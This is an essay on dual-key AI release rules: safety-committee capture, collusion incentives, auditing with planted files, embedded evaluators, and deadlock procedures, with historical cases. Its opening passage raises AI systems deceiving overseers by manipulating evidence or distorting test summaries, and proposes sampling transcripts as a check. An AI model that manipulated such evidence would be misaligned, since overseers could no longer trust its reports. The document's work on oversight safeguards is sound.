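Anthropic addresses this danger in its recommendations for the whole industry, which cover a stage at which AI could replace a company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. By then, AI systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might also be good at deception. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence at that stage, including carefully checking whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence.

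A committee should take precautions well before that stage, because a model can distort a summary through an ordinary mistake. The simplest precaution is for the committee's staff to read a random sample of the original test transcripts. If 1% of the transcripts show a problem that the summary omits, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Reading 300 transcripts at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. Sampling is less reliable for rarer problems. If only one transcript in a thousand shows the problem, the chance falls to 26%.

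The staff can also have a different model repeat the grading. One of the company's older models may be too weak to detect a subtle problem, while using a rival's model would require sending confidential material outside the company. In either case, the company should store the original records where the model under review can't change them.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work at an AI company with access to some of its internal models and records. They can give a committee evidence that management did not prepare. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development.

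In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to such arrangements. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, would have access similar to an employee's. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. The table gives the main terms.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
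| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, test records and monitoring data from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for six people over four months | Two reports; OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable |
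| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | Its own report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Some findings, but mainly advice to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms are narrower than the employee-level access Altman pledged in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to what he pledged. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, though he welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners.

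For a safety committee, receiving the full findings matters more than whether they can all be published. Transluce will give OpenAI's committee an unredacted report and can take concerns to it directly. This makes it harder for management to win the committee's consent by withholding bad news. But OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should reveal any serious obstruction, though only afterwards.

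Apollo's evaluators can also talk to OpenAI's staff, but they can publish what they learn from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A committee should ask to hear the unconfirmed claims too, since an employee's worry may be what it needs to investigate.

Evaluators can come under a company's influence too. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might buy it. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work for OpenAI. A committee could use that work without treating it as an independent check.

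The committee would get the most from embedded evaluators if it chose them, settled disputes over access and received all their reports in full. The company would have to trust more outsiders with its secrets, and its researchers would spend time answering the evaluators' questions. The evaluators would need to work at the company continuously, because a four-month assessment can't wait until a model is ready to launch. Evaluators who share an office with the company's staff for years tend to become friends with them, so the individual evaluators should rotate every year or two.

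### Pressure on the chief executive

Outsiders can also capture the chief executive's key. Investors can press the board to appoint someone more willing to launch. A cloud company can threaten to withhold the computing power that an AI company needs, or reduce its support. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered jobs to him and to OpenAI's staff. Altman returned as chief executive within days. No one has shown that Microsoft used this influence to force a particular release, but a partner that can help restore a chief executive could presumably make other requests.

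A government can offer a large contract, threaten to cancel one or issue a legal order. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether its safety committee reviewed the company's Pentagon contract.

If the chief executive gives in to pressure, the need for the committee's consent still limits the damage, which is one of the better arguments for having two keys. The company can also make the pressure less effective. Its contracts with investors, suppliers and governments should make any release date conditional on both consents, with no penalty if either key holder refuses. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with its safety policy. Some partners will pay less for a model that may arrive late, and some will go to a competitor.

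If the board replaces a chief executive who refused a release, the committee should hear that person's reasons for refusing before it accepts the successor's consent. This could delay a launch by a week or two, even if the board had good reasons for the change. No company rule can override a lawful government order, but the company can require the chief executive to show any such order to the committee, unless the law forbids it.

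### Stolen keys and false identities

A thief or an impostor doesn't need to influence anyone. The Ronin thieves stole signing keys, and the Bybit signers approved a disguised transaction. An impostor could also call the engineer who runs the release system and imitate the chief executive's voice. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with computer-generated copies of senior colleagues.

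A voice, a face or an email should never count as consent. The release system should immediately notify the chief executive and every committee member of each signature. A 24-hour wait between the last signature and the launch would give a key holder time to report a false signature. That delay seems acceptable for a new model but would be too long for an urgent safety fix.

### Warning signs

Someone who already has a dual-key rule can look for these signs of capture:

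- The chief executive can appoint, reappoint or dismiss a committee member, or can cut that person's pay.
- A member left soon after refusing consent, and nobody has published the reason.
- Most members joined under the present chief executive.
- The committee's only staff and lawyers are company employees.
- The company announces launch dates before the committee has decided.
- Evaluators keep asking for the same access, and management keeps refusing.
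- The model under review graded its own tests or wrote the summary.
- An investor, supplier or government customer can penalise the company for a late release.
- A key holder learns of their own signature from someone else.

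## Collusion and rubber-stamping between the key holders

An independent safety committee can still approve a release it ought to stop, because it wants the launch as much as the chief executive does. The formula R = C AND S protects only if at least one key holder is willing to refuse. If both want to launch a dangerous model, both consent, and the result is the same as if the company had no committee. The model clause wouldn't prevent this, since both key holders would have signed validly and given their reasons in writing.

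### Bargains, understandings and habit

In an explicit bargain, the chief executive might exchange favours for a committee member's approval, such as a well-paid advisory post or more computing power for safety research that the member cares about. Computing power is harder to recognise as a bribe because it doesn't make the member richer. Either bargain takes at least one conversation, which may leave messages or witnesses.

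The key holders can reach a tacit understanding without talking to each other. Each approves because both gain from the launch, or because both fear that a rival will launch first. That fear may be sincere, and an auditor can look for it in the written reasons. If a committee writes that the evidence is weak but a competitor will launch next week, others can at least judge the argument.

Habit can lead to the same approvals even when members have nothing to gain or fear. After nine launches that went well, refusing the tenth may feel like accusing colleagues of something. This resembles the relaxed checking in the earlier calculation, except that a member acting out of habit may read the whole file, notice a problem and still sign.

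Collusion can also start before or after the committee has looked at the evidence. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish an agreement to misreport a supervisor's findings from a payment to stop looking. A committee that never asks for a worrying test result leaves less evidence than one that hides it. In their model, the head of the organisation can ignore payments to stop looking if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. This is another reason to give the committee easy access to test records.

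### What keeps a checker honest

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper that became a 1986 article, Tirole (1985) studied organisations with three parties: a principal who owns the organisation, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who checks the agent and reports to the principal. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the agent wants hidden. The supervisor can hide this evidence but not forge it, so the agent can pay for silence. Tirole argued that such coalitions between supervisor and agent may considerably reduce both supervisory effort and communication.

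For a release rule, the chief executive is the agent and the committee is the supervisor. The principal is whoever the rule protects. In simplified form, let G be the chief executive's gain from a release and k the fraction of a secret payment's value that is left after the cost of hiding it. Let r be the committee's reward for a justified refusal, q the chance that a wrongful approval comes to light, and L what the committee would then lose. The chief executive can offer at most G, so the committee has no financial reason to collude if:

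r + qL ≥ kG

Suppose a launch would raise the value of the chief executive's shares by $40 million, and hiding a payment costs half its value. The chief executive could then offer the committee a payment worth up to $20 million to its members. Ordinary fees for committee work are far smaller, so the company has to make payments harder to hide and more likely to be discovered. Banning later jobs and contracts for committee members reduces the share of a payment's value that reaches them, because it removes the easiest ways to pay.

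Raising r is riskier, because if the company paid members for every refusal, they would gain by refusing safe models. It could instead pay them for documenting a fault that an outside engineer can reproduce, since they can't easily invent one.

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, found that dividing the checking among several regulators can help even if all of them might be corruptible, because each regulator then has less room to make a corrupt deal.

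In an invented example, one inspector checks a company's security and another checks its model's knowledge of biology. Hiding a security fault is worth $10 million to the company if the biology inspector has found nothing, but only $2 million if the biology inspector has found a fault that will delay the launch anyway. The security inspector doesn't know which is true, so can be sure of a deal only by asking for $2 million or less. An honest report therefore has to be worth $2 million to the security inspector, instead of the $10 million it might take if one person checked everything.

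Laffont and Martimort note that the result holds only for "safe" offers, which the company would accept whatever its situation. An inspector willing to risk a rejection could still ask for $10 million. The advantage also disappears if the inspectors share what they know first. A chief executive and a committee who receive the same file at the same meeting have nothing to be uncertain about, which is another reason for each to write a provisional decision separately.

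### When committee members own shares

If committee members own shares in the company, nobody has to offer them anything. Let H be the value of a member's shares, u the rise in the share price on release, and d the fall if the company turns out to have released a dangerous model. L is now the member's other losses, such as fees and reputation. With no reward for refusing, a member does at least as well by refusing a dangerous model if:

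q(L + dH) ≥ uH

Suppose a committee member owns $3 million in shares, and launching a dangerous model would raise the share price by 4%, a gain of $120,000. If there is a 10% chance that the wrongful approval is discovered, and discovery would cost the member $500,000 in future income and 10% of the shares' value, a total of $800,000, the expected loss is $80,000. Approving the model therefore leaves the member $40,000 better off on average. If all five members own similar stakes, they all have the same incentive to approve, even if they never discuss it.

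With these numbers, the temptation disappears if the member owns less than about $1.67 million in shares, or if the chance of discovery rises to 15%. Many people would refuse anyway out of conscience, but a rule shouldn't depend on that.

Owning shares gives members some reason to care about the company's long-term value, and in the example it adds $30,000 to the expected loss. But members can lose only what their shares are worth, which is far less than the harm an epidemic would do to other people. A member who sells before the harm comes to light also avoids the fall in the share price.

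### Bribery games with two officials

Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to conduct a piece of business. Economists have tested it with bribery games, and the results conflict.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) ran such a game with 192 participants at the University of Munich. A client could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then do the client a favour, or keep the money and do nothing. The favour cost the official 4 units and gave the client 16, but took 24 from other participants or from a donation to Doctors without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

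In some groups, two officials had to agree. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could chat online for a minute, and after that either could block the deal.

With one official, 25% of possible deals ended in a corrupt favour. With two, the share rose to 47% when each received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. It would have fallen to about 6% if each official had agreed a quarter of the time and decided independently. Pairs rewarded large bribes more often than single officials did, and they seem to have been better at sustaining a profitable relationship.

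The veto often failed to stop the favour even when one official initially wanted to use it. Pairs who first disagreed still granted the favour in 73% of cases with full bribes and 53% with split ones. Of the officials' 132 chat statements, 56% contained an argument about how to earn more, and only 12% mentioned the harm to others. When someone raised the harm, an argument for cooperating with the client usually followed, and most of those deals went ahead.

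By contrast, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's *Do two bribe less than one?* (2019) found that requiring two people to agree before paying a bribe made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* (Fan, Ying and colleagues, 2019) also found that the four-eyes principle reduced corruption, because it made the outcome less certain. The benefit disappeared when the game included go-betweens who knew the lowest bribe an official would accept.

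Communication may explain much of the disagreement. Horten (2018) points out in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* that Schikora's officials could chat, but Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's bribers couldn't. Horten tested this with 177 people in a student project at the University of Passau. Individual officials accepted about half the bribes whether or not they could chat. Without a chat, both officials accepted the bribe in 25% of cases, the rate two independent decisions would produce. With a 30-second chat, both accepted in 41% of cases, and they also agreed more often to reject.

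This is weak evidence, because the participants played for snacks and the same people decided several times. But it fits the earlier calculation, in which two checkers catch fewer problems if their mistakes overlap. Key holders still need to talk, but they should record their separate views first and keep minutes of the discussion. A shared adviser who privately tells the chief executive what the committee will accept could do the same damage as the go-betweens.

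### Lying together about dice

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied pairs who could earn money by lying together, whereas the officials in the bribery games gained from a third person. One player privately rolled a die and reported the number. The other saw that report, then privately rolled another die and reported a number. If the two reports matched, each player earned that many euros. Otherwise, neither earned anything. Each of the 20 pairs played 20 rounds.

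Honest pairs would have matched in about 3.3 of the 20 rounds on average, but the pairs reported an average of 16.3 matches, or 81.5%. People who played both parts alone reported matches in 55% of rounds. Half of the second players reported a match in every round, including all five whose partner always reported a six and five of the other 15. One player's obvious lying seems to have encouraged the other's.

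When the second player earned a fixed €1 per round, matches fell to 8.3 out of 20. Fixed pay cut the lying sharply, but the second players still lied to benefit their partners. Fixing the first player's pay instead had nearly the same effect. Weisel and Shalvi got similar results in Britain. Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues repeated the main version of the game in *The collaborative roots of corruption?* (2017). *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* describes their result as similar but smaller.

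*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 10,923 people in experiments of this kind. Groups lied more when the stakes were higher, when no third party suffered, and when the experiment took place in a laboratory rather than in the field. People lied more if their partners did, and lying increased over repeated rounds.

Members of a safety committee sign under their own names, and a bad decision could hurt many people, which should make them more honest than these players. However, they may also have far more money at stake and work together for years, which could make collusion easier. They rarely know for certain that a model is dangerous, so they can approve it without feeling that they are lying. The experiments show that adding a second signature can fail badly when both signers profit from approval, but not how often a real committee would collude.

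### Making collusion harder

The dice game supports pay that doesn't depend on releases, but suggests that such pay isn't enough, because loyalty to a partner remained. A fixed fee also gives members little reason to work hard.

**Staggered terms** slow capture and break up long relationships. The remaining members have to explain any unspoken understanding to each newcomer, who might object. But the committee loses some experience whenever a member leaves, and newcomers can pick up bad habits. A substitute who takes over a member's work for a few weeks, as happens during compulsory leave at banks, might notice some problems with less loss of experience.

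If the key holders publish their reasons, outsiders can compare what each one wrote with what later happened. A member who wants to look honest therefore has more to lose by colluding or rubber-stamping. But publication could reveal how to get around a safeguard, and members may start writing vague reasons to protect themselves from lawsuits. The company can publish a version without dangerous details and give the full text to an outside auditor.

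Protected reporting matters because staff may know that both key holders have ignored a problem. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

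The law's special protection covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor who runs tests, or an engineer who sees a problem by chance, may not be covered. Internal reports also do little good if they reach only the people who are colluding. A company could extend the same protection by contract to everyone who works on a release, and let them report directly to an outside body. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and investigating them takes time.

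Reporting can even help people collude. In a separate paper on whistle-blowing, Schikora notes that two earlier experiments found more corrupt deals when participants could report each other. This may be because the threat of a report stops either side from backing out. Protecting staff who took no part in the deal doesn't create this problem. Leib suggests forgiving people who did take part if they come forward. This could break up a deal early, though a member might join one knowing they would be forgiven if they confessed.

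### A third key outside the company

If the chief executive and the committee both want the wrong thing, an outside body with a third key can still stop the release. With X for its consent, the rule becomes:

R = C AND S AND X

In the earlier example, 21.8% of dangerous models get past both key holders. If the two also collude on 10% of dangerous models and always pass those, the share released rises to 29.6%. Adding a third key holder who is as careful as the committee and does not collude would cut this to about 18%. Without collusion, the third key lowers the share only from 21.8% to 16.4%, so it helps more when the other two collude.

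Requiring a third consent would raise the share of safe models blocked from 14.5% to about 23%. Each release would also take longer, and more outsiders would need access to confidential systems. The company could limit these drawbacks by requiring the third consent only before it publishes weights or releases a model above a high danger threshold.

A government agency, a nonprofit evaluator or an independent trust could hold the third key. An agency might use it for political reasons, while an evaluator that depends on the company's fees might join the collusion. The third holder should have some evidence of its own, so that the other two can't be sure what it knows.

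One body could also hold a key at every leading company. This would weaken the argument that a rival will launch first, because the rival would need the same body's consent. But a mistake by that body could let several companies release dangerous models.

### Auditing for rubber-stamping

An auditor can compare the committee's record with how it reached its decisions. None of the measures in the table is enough alone.

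| Measure | What should raise suspicion | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, delays and added conditions | None over many difficult cases | Management fixes problems before asking for consent |
| Time spent on the file | Members sign minutes after receiving a long report | They followed the tests for weeks |
| Written reasons | The committee repeats the company's judgments, including its mistakes | Both are describing the same facts |
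| Planted files | Members approve files with serious defects | The defects were unrealistically hard to find |

Delays deserve as much attention as refusals. The company should not set a target for either, because committee members could meet it by delaying harmless updates. Members can also easily fake records of their reading time by leaving a document open. An auditor will learn more by asking members to say, without their notes, which result worried them most and what would have changed their decision.

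A planted file is a realistic release request in which the auditor has put a defect. The auditor might remove a failed test run, or attach results from a different version of the model. Both key holders should receive such files without warning, and the auditor should reveal each one as soon as both have decided. The release system must be unable to act on signatures given on a planted file. These exercises take time and may annoy committee members. Someone might also dismiss a real defect as a planted one, so the committee should investigate every defect as if it were real.

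### What ten approvals prove

Suppose a committee has considered ten releases and refused none. If it refuses a fraction x of the cases it sees, and the cases are independent, the chance of such a record is:

(1 − x)¹⁰

A committee that refuses 5% of cases has about a 60% chance of approving ten in a row. The chance is 35% if it refuses 10% of cases, and nearly 6% even if it refuses 25%. An auditor would need to see 59 approvals in a row to rule out a 5% refusal rate with the usual 95% confidence.

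In the earlier example, the careful committee refuses about 12.5% of the models that the chief executive has already approved. It would therefore approve ten in a row about 26% of the time, while a committee that approves everything would do so every time. After ten straight approvals, an auditor who began with a 50% suspicion of rubber-stamping should raise it to about 79%, and one who began at 10% should raise it only to about 30%.

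Planted files can settle the question much faster. The careful committee misses 20% of dangerous models when the evidence isn't misleading. If the planted defects are about as hard to find, the committee would miss three in a row less than 1% of the time. Three misses would raise the auditor's suspicion from 50% to about 99%.

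## Deadlock between the chief executive and the committee

A committee that takes its job seriously will sometimes refuse a release that the chief executive wants. The rule's designer has to decide whether to include a procedure for breaking the deadlock. Any such procedure affects the dispute from the start, because both sides know what will happen if they don't agree.

### Who gains from waiting

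Deadlock favors whichever side opposes the release. Because both the chief executive and the safety committee must consent, either can prevent a release by doing nothing, while the side that wants it has to persuade the other. This usually helps the committee, but it helps the chief executive when the committee has consented to a release that the chief executive opposes.

Delay also costs the company money, which strengthens the committee's bargaining position. Suppose each day of delay costs w dollars, and the release will go ahead in n days whatever the committee decides. The chief executive then saves money by accepting any safeguard whose total cost, including the delay it causes, is less than:

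wn

If each day of delay costs $2 million and the committee can block the release for ten more days, it can get the chief executive to accept safeguards costing up to $20 million. A plain dual-key rule sets no limit on the delay, so the chief executive might accept conditions that cost almost as much as the release is worth. This is useful if the conditions reduce a real danger, but a committee could also use this power to demand something unrelated, such as a larger budget.

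The committee can also tire of a deadlock. Its members may face angry staff and newspaper stories about the product they are holding up, and after a month they may doubt their own judgment. A chief executive who can make refusal unpleasant enough may get their consent without persuading them.

### When waiting is dangerous

A default of "no release" seems cautious, but it leaves everything else as it was, including any flawed model that customers already use.

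When deciding whether to consent to a new model's release, the committee should compare it with the model already in service, rather than with no model. Suppose people have 10 million conversations a day with an older model, and it gives dangerous help in three out of every million. A replacement would do so in only one out of every million, but the committee refuses it because it is better at hacking. During a 30-day deadlock, the older model gives dangerous help 900 times, compared with 300 for the replacement. The committee may still be right to refuse, because one serious hacking incident could do more harm than the 600 additional cases of dangerous help.

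A deadlock can also delay safety fixes. A retrained model that refuses dangerous requests more reliably may also write better code, and that improvement would disqualify it from the fast path for urgent fixes. The chief executive and the committee could then spend weeks arguing about its coding ability while the original fault remained.

Either the chief executive or the committee could stop the older model without the other's consent, but both may hesitate. The chief executive would cost the company revenue, and the committee would be blamed for cutting off customers. The rule can make them address this by requiring any refusal of a replacement to include a written decision on whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the older model.

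### The UN and NATO in Bosnia

The United Nations and NATO shared control of air power during the Bosnian war, where delay could cost lives. The UN had peacekeepers on the ground and a mandate to deter attacks on six "safe areas", while NATO had the aircraft. Under an arrangement NATO approved on August 9, 1993, the UN Secretary-General had to authorise the first use of air power. Later air strikes needed the agreement of both the UN's force commander and NATO's southern commander, each of whom had to have authority to proceed, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999).

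NATO and the UN wanted different things from the arrangement. NATO hoped to force the Bosnian Serb army to lift its siege of Sarajevo, while the UN feared that the Serbs would retaliate against its lightly armed peacekeepers. In April 1994, the Serbs took about 150 UN personnel hostage after air attacks near Goražde.

NATO and the UN both used their vetoes over air strikes. After the Serbs shot down a NATO aircraft in April 1994, NATO's commander refused to attack more individual tanks and guns and would approve only larger strategic targets. That November, NATO wanted to disable the whole of Udbina airfield, including its aircraft, but the UN would approve only an attack on the runway, so NATO bombed only the runway.

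Threats made under the arrangement had some early success. In February 1994, after a mortar attack on a Sarajevo market killed 68 people, NATO threatened air strikes while UN officers negotiated, and many of the heavy weapons around the city were withdrawn or put under UN control. Yasushi Akashi, the UN's Special Representative, later defended this as "rather skillful use of the threat of air strikes" in a discussion published by YU Historija. But such a threat works only as long as the other side believes that both NATO and the UN might approve the strikes.

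### How requests stalled at Srebrenica

The UN's key required a chain of approvals. A request from the Dutch peacekeepers in the safe area of Srebrenica had to pass through UN headquarters in Tuzla and Sarajevo before it reached the force commander and Akashi in Zagreb. The first request for air support anywhere in Bosnia, in March 1994, had already failed because approval took too long.

The Bosnian Serb army attacked Srebrenica on July 6, 1995. Over the next two days, officers in Sarajevo turned down the Dutch battalion's requests for close air support, meaning air attacks to protect peacekeepers under fire. Nobody at UN headquarters in New York seems to have known about these requests. On July 9, the UN warned the Serbs that it would call in aircraft if they attacked a Dutch blocking position south of the town.

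Serb infantry advanced the next evening. The force commander had aircraft on standby but decided to wait for daylight, partly because they might hit friendly troops. The Dutch commander also thought aircraft would not help at that moment and asked for them to be ready at 6 a.m.

On the morning of July 11, the Dutch soldiers sat in their bunkers expecting massive air strikes, while their superiors waited to hear that the Serbs had resumed their attack. A faulty fax line or the wrong form may have delayed a request by half an hour. The aircraft, in the air since 6 a.m., went back to Italy to refuel. Akashi approved close air support at 12:17 p.m., but the town had fallen by the time NATO dropped two bombs at about 2:40 p.m. Serb forces then murdered thousands of men and boys.

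Nobody can know whether earlier air attacks would have saved the town. The United Nations concluded that even the narrowest reading of its mandate clearly justified close air support. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015), people who took part in these events agreed at a conference that year that the "cumbersome" dual-key system had hampered an effective response.

At Srebrenica, most of the delay happened inside the UN. NATO's aircraft were available, but requests for them failed or slowed down before the UN consented. A safety committee could cause similar problems if a release request had to pass through its staff, a technical panel and a lawyer before any member saw it. Each could reject or delay the request, and the chief executive might not know whom to persuade. Staff should be able to comment on a request but not reject it, and every member should receive it on the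 day it arrives.

### Moving the UN's key to a military commander

In late July 1995, the Secretary-General gave the UN's authority over air strikes to the force commander in Zagreb. NATO had just approved a stronger response to attacks on Goražde, which it soon extended to other safe areas. Akashi worried that this would make air strikes almost automatic, but the Secretary-General overruled him.

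The change had its first major test on August 28, when a mortar round killed 37 people at the same Sarajevo market. The force commander was away, so the key had passed to Rupert Smith, the UN commander in Sarajevo. Smith waited until a group of peacekeepers had left Serb-held territory, then turned the key at about 8 p.m., nine hours after the attack. NATO's bombing began early on August 30. By September 3, civilian traffic could use a road into Sarajevo without Serb permission.

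Moving the key removed several steps at which a request could stall. But the UN had also withdrawn exposed peacekeepers from Serb territory, a new ground force had arrived with heavy guns, and Croatian troops had defeated Serb forces elsewhere. Under these conditions, the old chain of approvals might also have worked better than it had in July.

The UN gave up much of its political control in exchange. Smith consulted neither his superiors nor the countries whose soldiers might suffer retaliation, and headquarters learned of the decision six hours later. UN officials had feared that they might not be able to withdraw their consent once they gave it. Akashi then told the Bosnian Serb leader that UN officials were "not in a position to stop those operations". NATO's commander had announced that the strikes would continue until he and the UN commander both judged that the threat to Sarajevo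 had ended. On those terms, neither commander could end the bombing alone, as a one-key stop would have allowed, and either could prolong it by disagreeing.

A safety committee could let one expert member consent on its behalf when time is short. This would be much faster, but the other members might learn of the release from the news. A safer version would let the expert approve only changes that the company can reverse within hours, notify every member immediately, and let any of them stop the release.

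### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

One side can also try to end a dispute by removing the other. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned five days later after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI had no rule requiring both Altman and the board to consent to a release, and the dispute wasn't about a single release. Former director Helen Toner testified in 2026 that the board dismissed him over a "pattern of behavior", including problems with honesty and candour (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

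The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but hadn't secured enough support. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist and a director, testified that he had been considering his concerns for about a year. Altman said the dismissal took him completely by surprise and that the board gave little explanation beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming (Quartz, 2026). He had an obvious interest in making the board's reasons sound weak, but Murati, whom the board put in charge after removing him, also pressed directors for a fuller justification and wanted him to stay. She thought the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", the Khaleej Times reported.

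Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed a letter calling for Altman's return. She testified that she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to an account reposted by Sarkari Forms. The staff's threat to leave gave them more leverage than the directors had through the board's formal powers. Tasha McCauley, a director on the side opposing Altman, resigned after his reinstatement, Piedmont Exedra reported.

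A safety committee that tried to have a popular chief executive dismissed could fail in the same way, and its members could lose their seats. It would usually do better to refuse the particular release and publish its reasons. Staff might not threaten to resign over a six-week delay, and the committee would still be in place for the next decision.

### What joint ventures do about deadlock

Two companies that each own half of a joint venture can block each other on every important decision, so their contract often includes a procedure for deadlock. Typically, the dispute first goes to senior executives of the two parent companies who haven't been arguing over it. If they can't settle it within a fixed period, it goes to a mediator or, for a technical question, an independent expert.

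The last step in a joint venture contract's deadlock procedure is often to separate the owners. In a "shoot-out", one owner names a price per share, and the other must either buy or sell at that price. Naming an unfairly low price is risky because the other owner can buy at that price. But a rich owner may still be able to buy the other's shares cheaply if the other can't raise the money. If the contract has no such term, Delaware law lets a court dissolve a deadlocked joint venture that has two equal owners.

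The early steps would suit an AI company, but the shoot-out would not, because a safety committee has no shares to sell and buying out either party would leave the other to decide on releases alone.

### TransPerfect

The translation company TransPerfect is an example of deadlock between equal owners with no workable way out. Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe started it in 1992 and later became joint chief executives and the only two directors. Elting owned half the shares, and Shawe in effect controlled the other half, including one share in his mother's name. They were engaged until 1997, and their personal quarrel grew into a business one.

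Shawe and Elting each blocked the other's plans to win concessions on something else, a tactic the trial court called "mutual hostaging". They fought over acquisitions, payments to the owners, hiring, bonuses and office locations. Each repeatedly gave in to the other's requests to get consent in return. New York Business Divorce (2015) describes one episode in which Elting eventually gave in to a request from Shawe.

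The company stayed profitable, but it made no acquisitions after 2013. Acquisitions had generally brought in 16.5% to 20% of its annual revenue. Employees who received contradictory orders began to leave. In *Shawe v. Elting*, Seitz (2017) explained for the majority of the Delaware Supreme Court why the trial judge was entitled to order a sale. The judge had first appointed a mediator and given the owners more time, but they still couldn't agree. He had also considered appointing a third director to break ties, but because the owners were fairly young, an outsider might have had to settle their quarrels for decades.

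The trial court ordered the sale of TransPerfect in August 2015. After the appeal failed, a court-appointed custodian looked for a buyer from March to November 2017, and the court approved a sale to Shawe in February 2018, according to Fox Rothschild (2018). According to TransPerfect, the $770 million deal gave Shawe full control and ended more than three years of litigation. The trial judge had found that Shawe spied on Elting and falsified company records, so ending a deadlock by separating the parties doesn't necessarily favour the one who behaved better.

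A release rule should therefore make it difficult for the chief executive or the committee to withhold consent in order to gain something unrelated. Whichever of them refuses should give reasons that concern the release itself, and neither should be able to trade consent for a budget, an appointment or a different release. The judge's objection to a permanent tie-breaker also applies to AI companies. If one outsider settled every dispute, both sides would start arguing to persuade that person, who would in effect decide every contested release.

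### Ways out, and whom they favour

| Way out | Whom it usually favours | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline, then no release | The committee | A mistaken refusal stands |
| Deadline, then release | The chief executive | The company gains by stalling |
| Conditional or partial release | The chief executive, slightly | A small release creates pressure for a larger one |
| Outside expert's ruling | Whoever chooses the expert and writes the question | The expert decides how much risk is acceptable |
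| Appeal to the full board | Usually the chief executive | Directors may put revenue first |
| Published supermajority override after a delay | The chief executive, if support is broad | The committee's refusal is no longer final |

A partial release is often the best first step, because it can produce evidence about the disagreement. If the committee fears that customers will get around a safeguard, the company can let 500 known users try to do so for a month while it monitors them. A partial release won't help if the model's weights are published, because nobody can recall them.

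An outside expert is most useful for questions of fact, such as whether a model helps a beginner make a pathogen. The chief executive and the committee should agree on a list of experts before a dispute starts. The expert could also choose one side's final proposal without changing it, which gives both sides a reason to avoid extreme demands. But a proposal halfway between a safe release and a dangerous one may still be dangerous, so the expert should be able to reject both proposals.

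The outcome of an appeal to the board depends on who the directors are. They hire the chief executive, who may also sit on the board, and they answer to shareholders who want revenue. Letting a simple majority of directors settle the deadlock could therefore make the committee's veto merely advisory.

A supermajority override is harder to use. With V for a valid override, the rule becomes:

R = (C AND S) OR (C AND V)

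A rule that lets the board override the committee is weaker than a strict dual-key rule, and the company shouldn't call it one. Suppose eight of ten directors must vote for an override, which takes effect 30 days after the board publishes its reasons. The chief executive then needs to persuade most of the board, and outsiders have a month to object. If three committee members also sit on the board, they can block any override by voting together, so an override would work only when the committee was divided. If committee members can't vote on overrides, the threshold should be a share of the remaining directors, none of whom should report to the chief executive.

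An override should never apply to publishing weights. For other releases, it offers some protection against a committee that has stopped considering evidence.

### A standstill clause

A deadline or an override achieves little if one side can replace the other before it arrives. Removal is a means of influence at any time, but the temptation is greatest during a dispute. A standstill clause could read:

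> While a release request is pending, and for 90 days after a refusal, no one may remove the Chief Executive or a member of the Safety Committee, change the Committee's size, or cut its pay or budget. An independent trustee may allow a removal for serious misconduct unrelated to the refusal.

Without the 90-day period, the company could withdraw its request, replace the committee and apply again the next day. The clause should also extend any member's term that would expire during a dispute.

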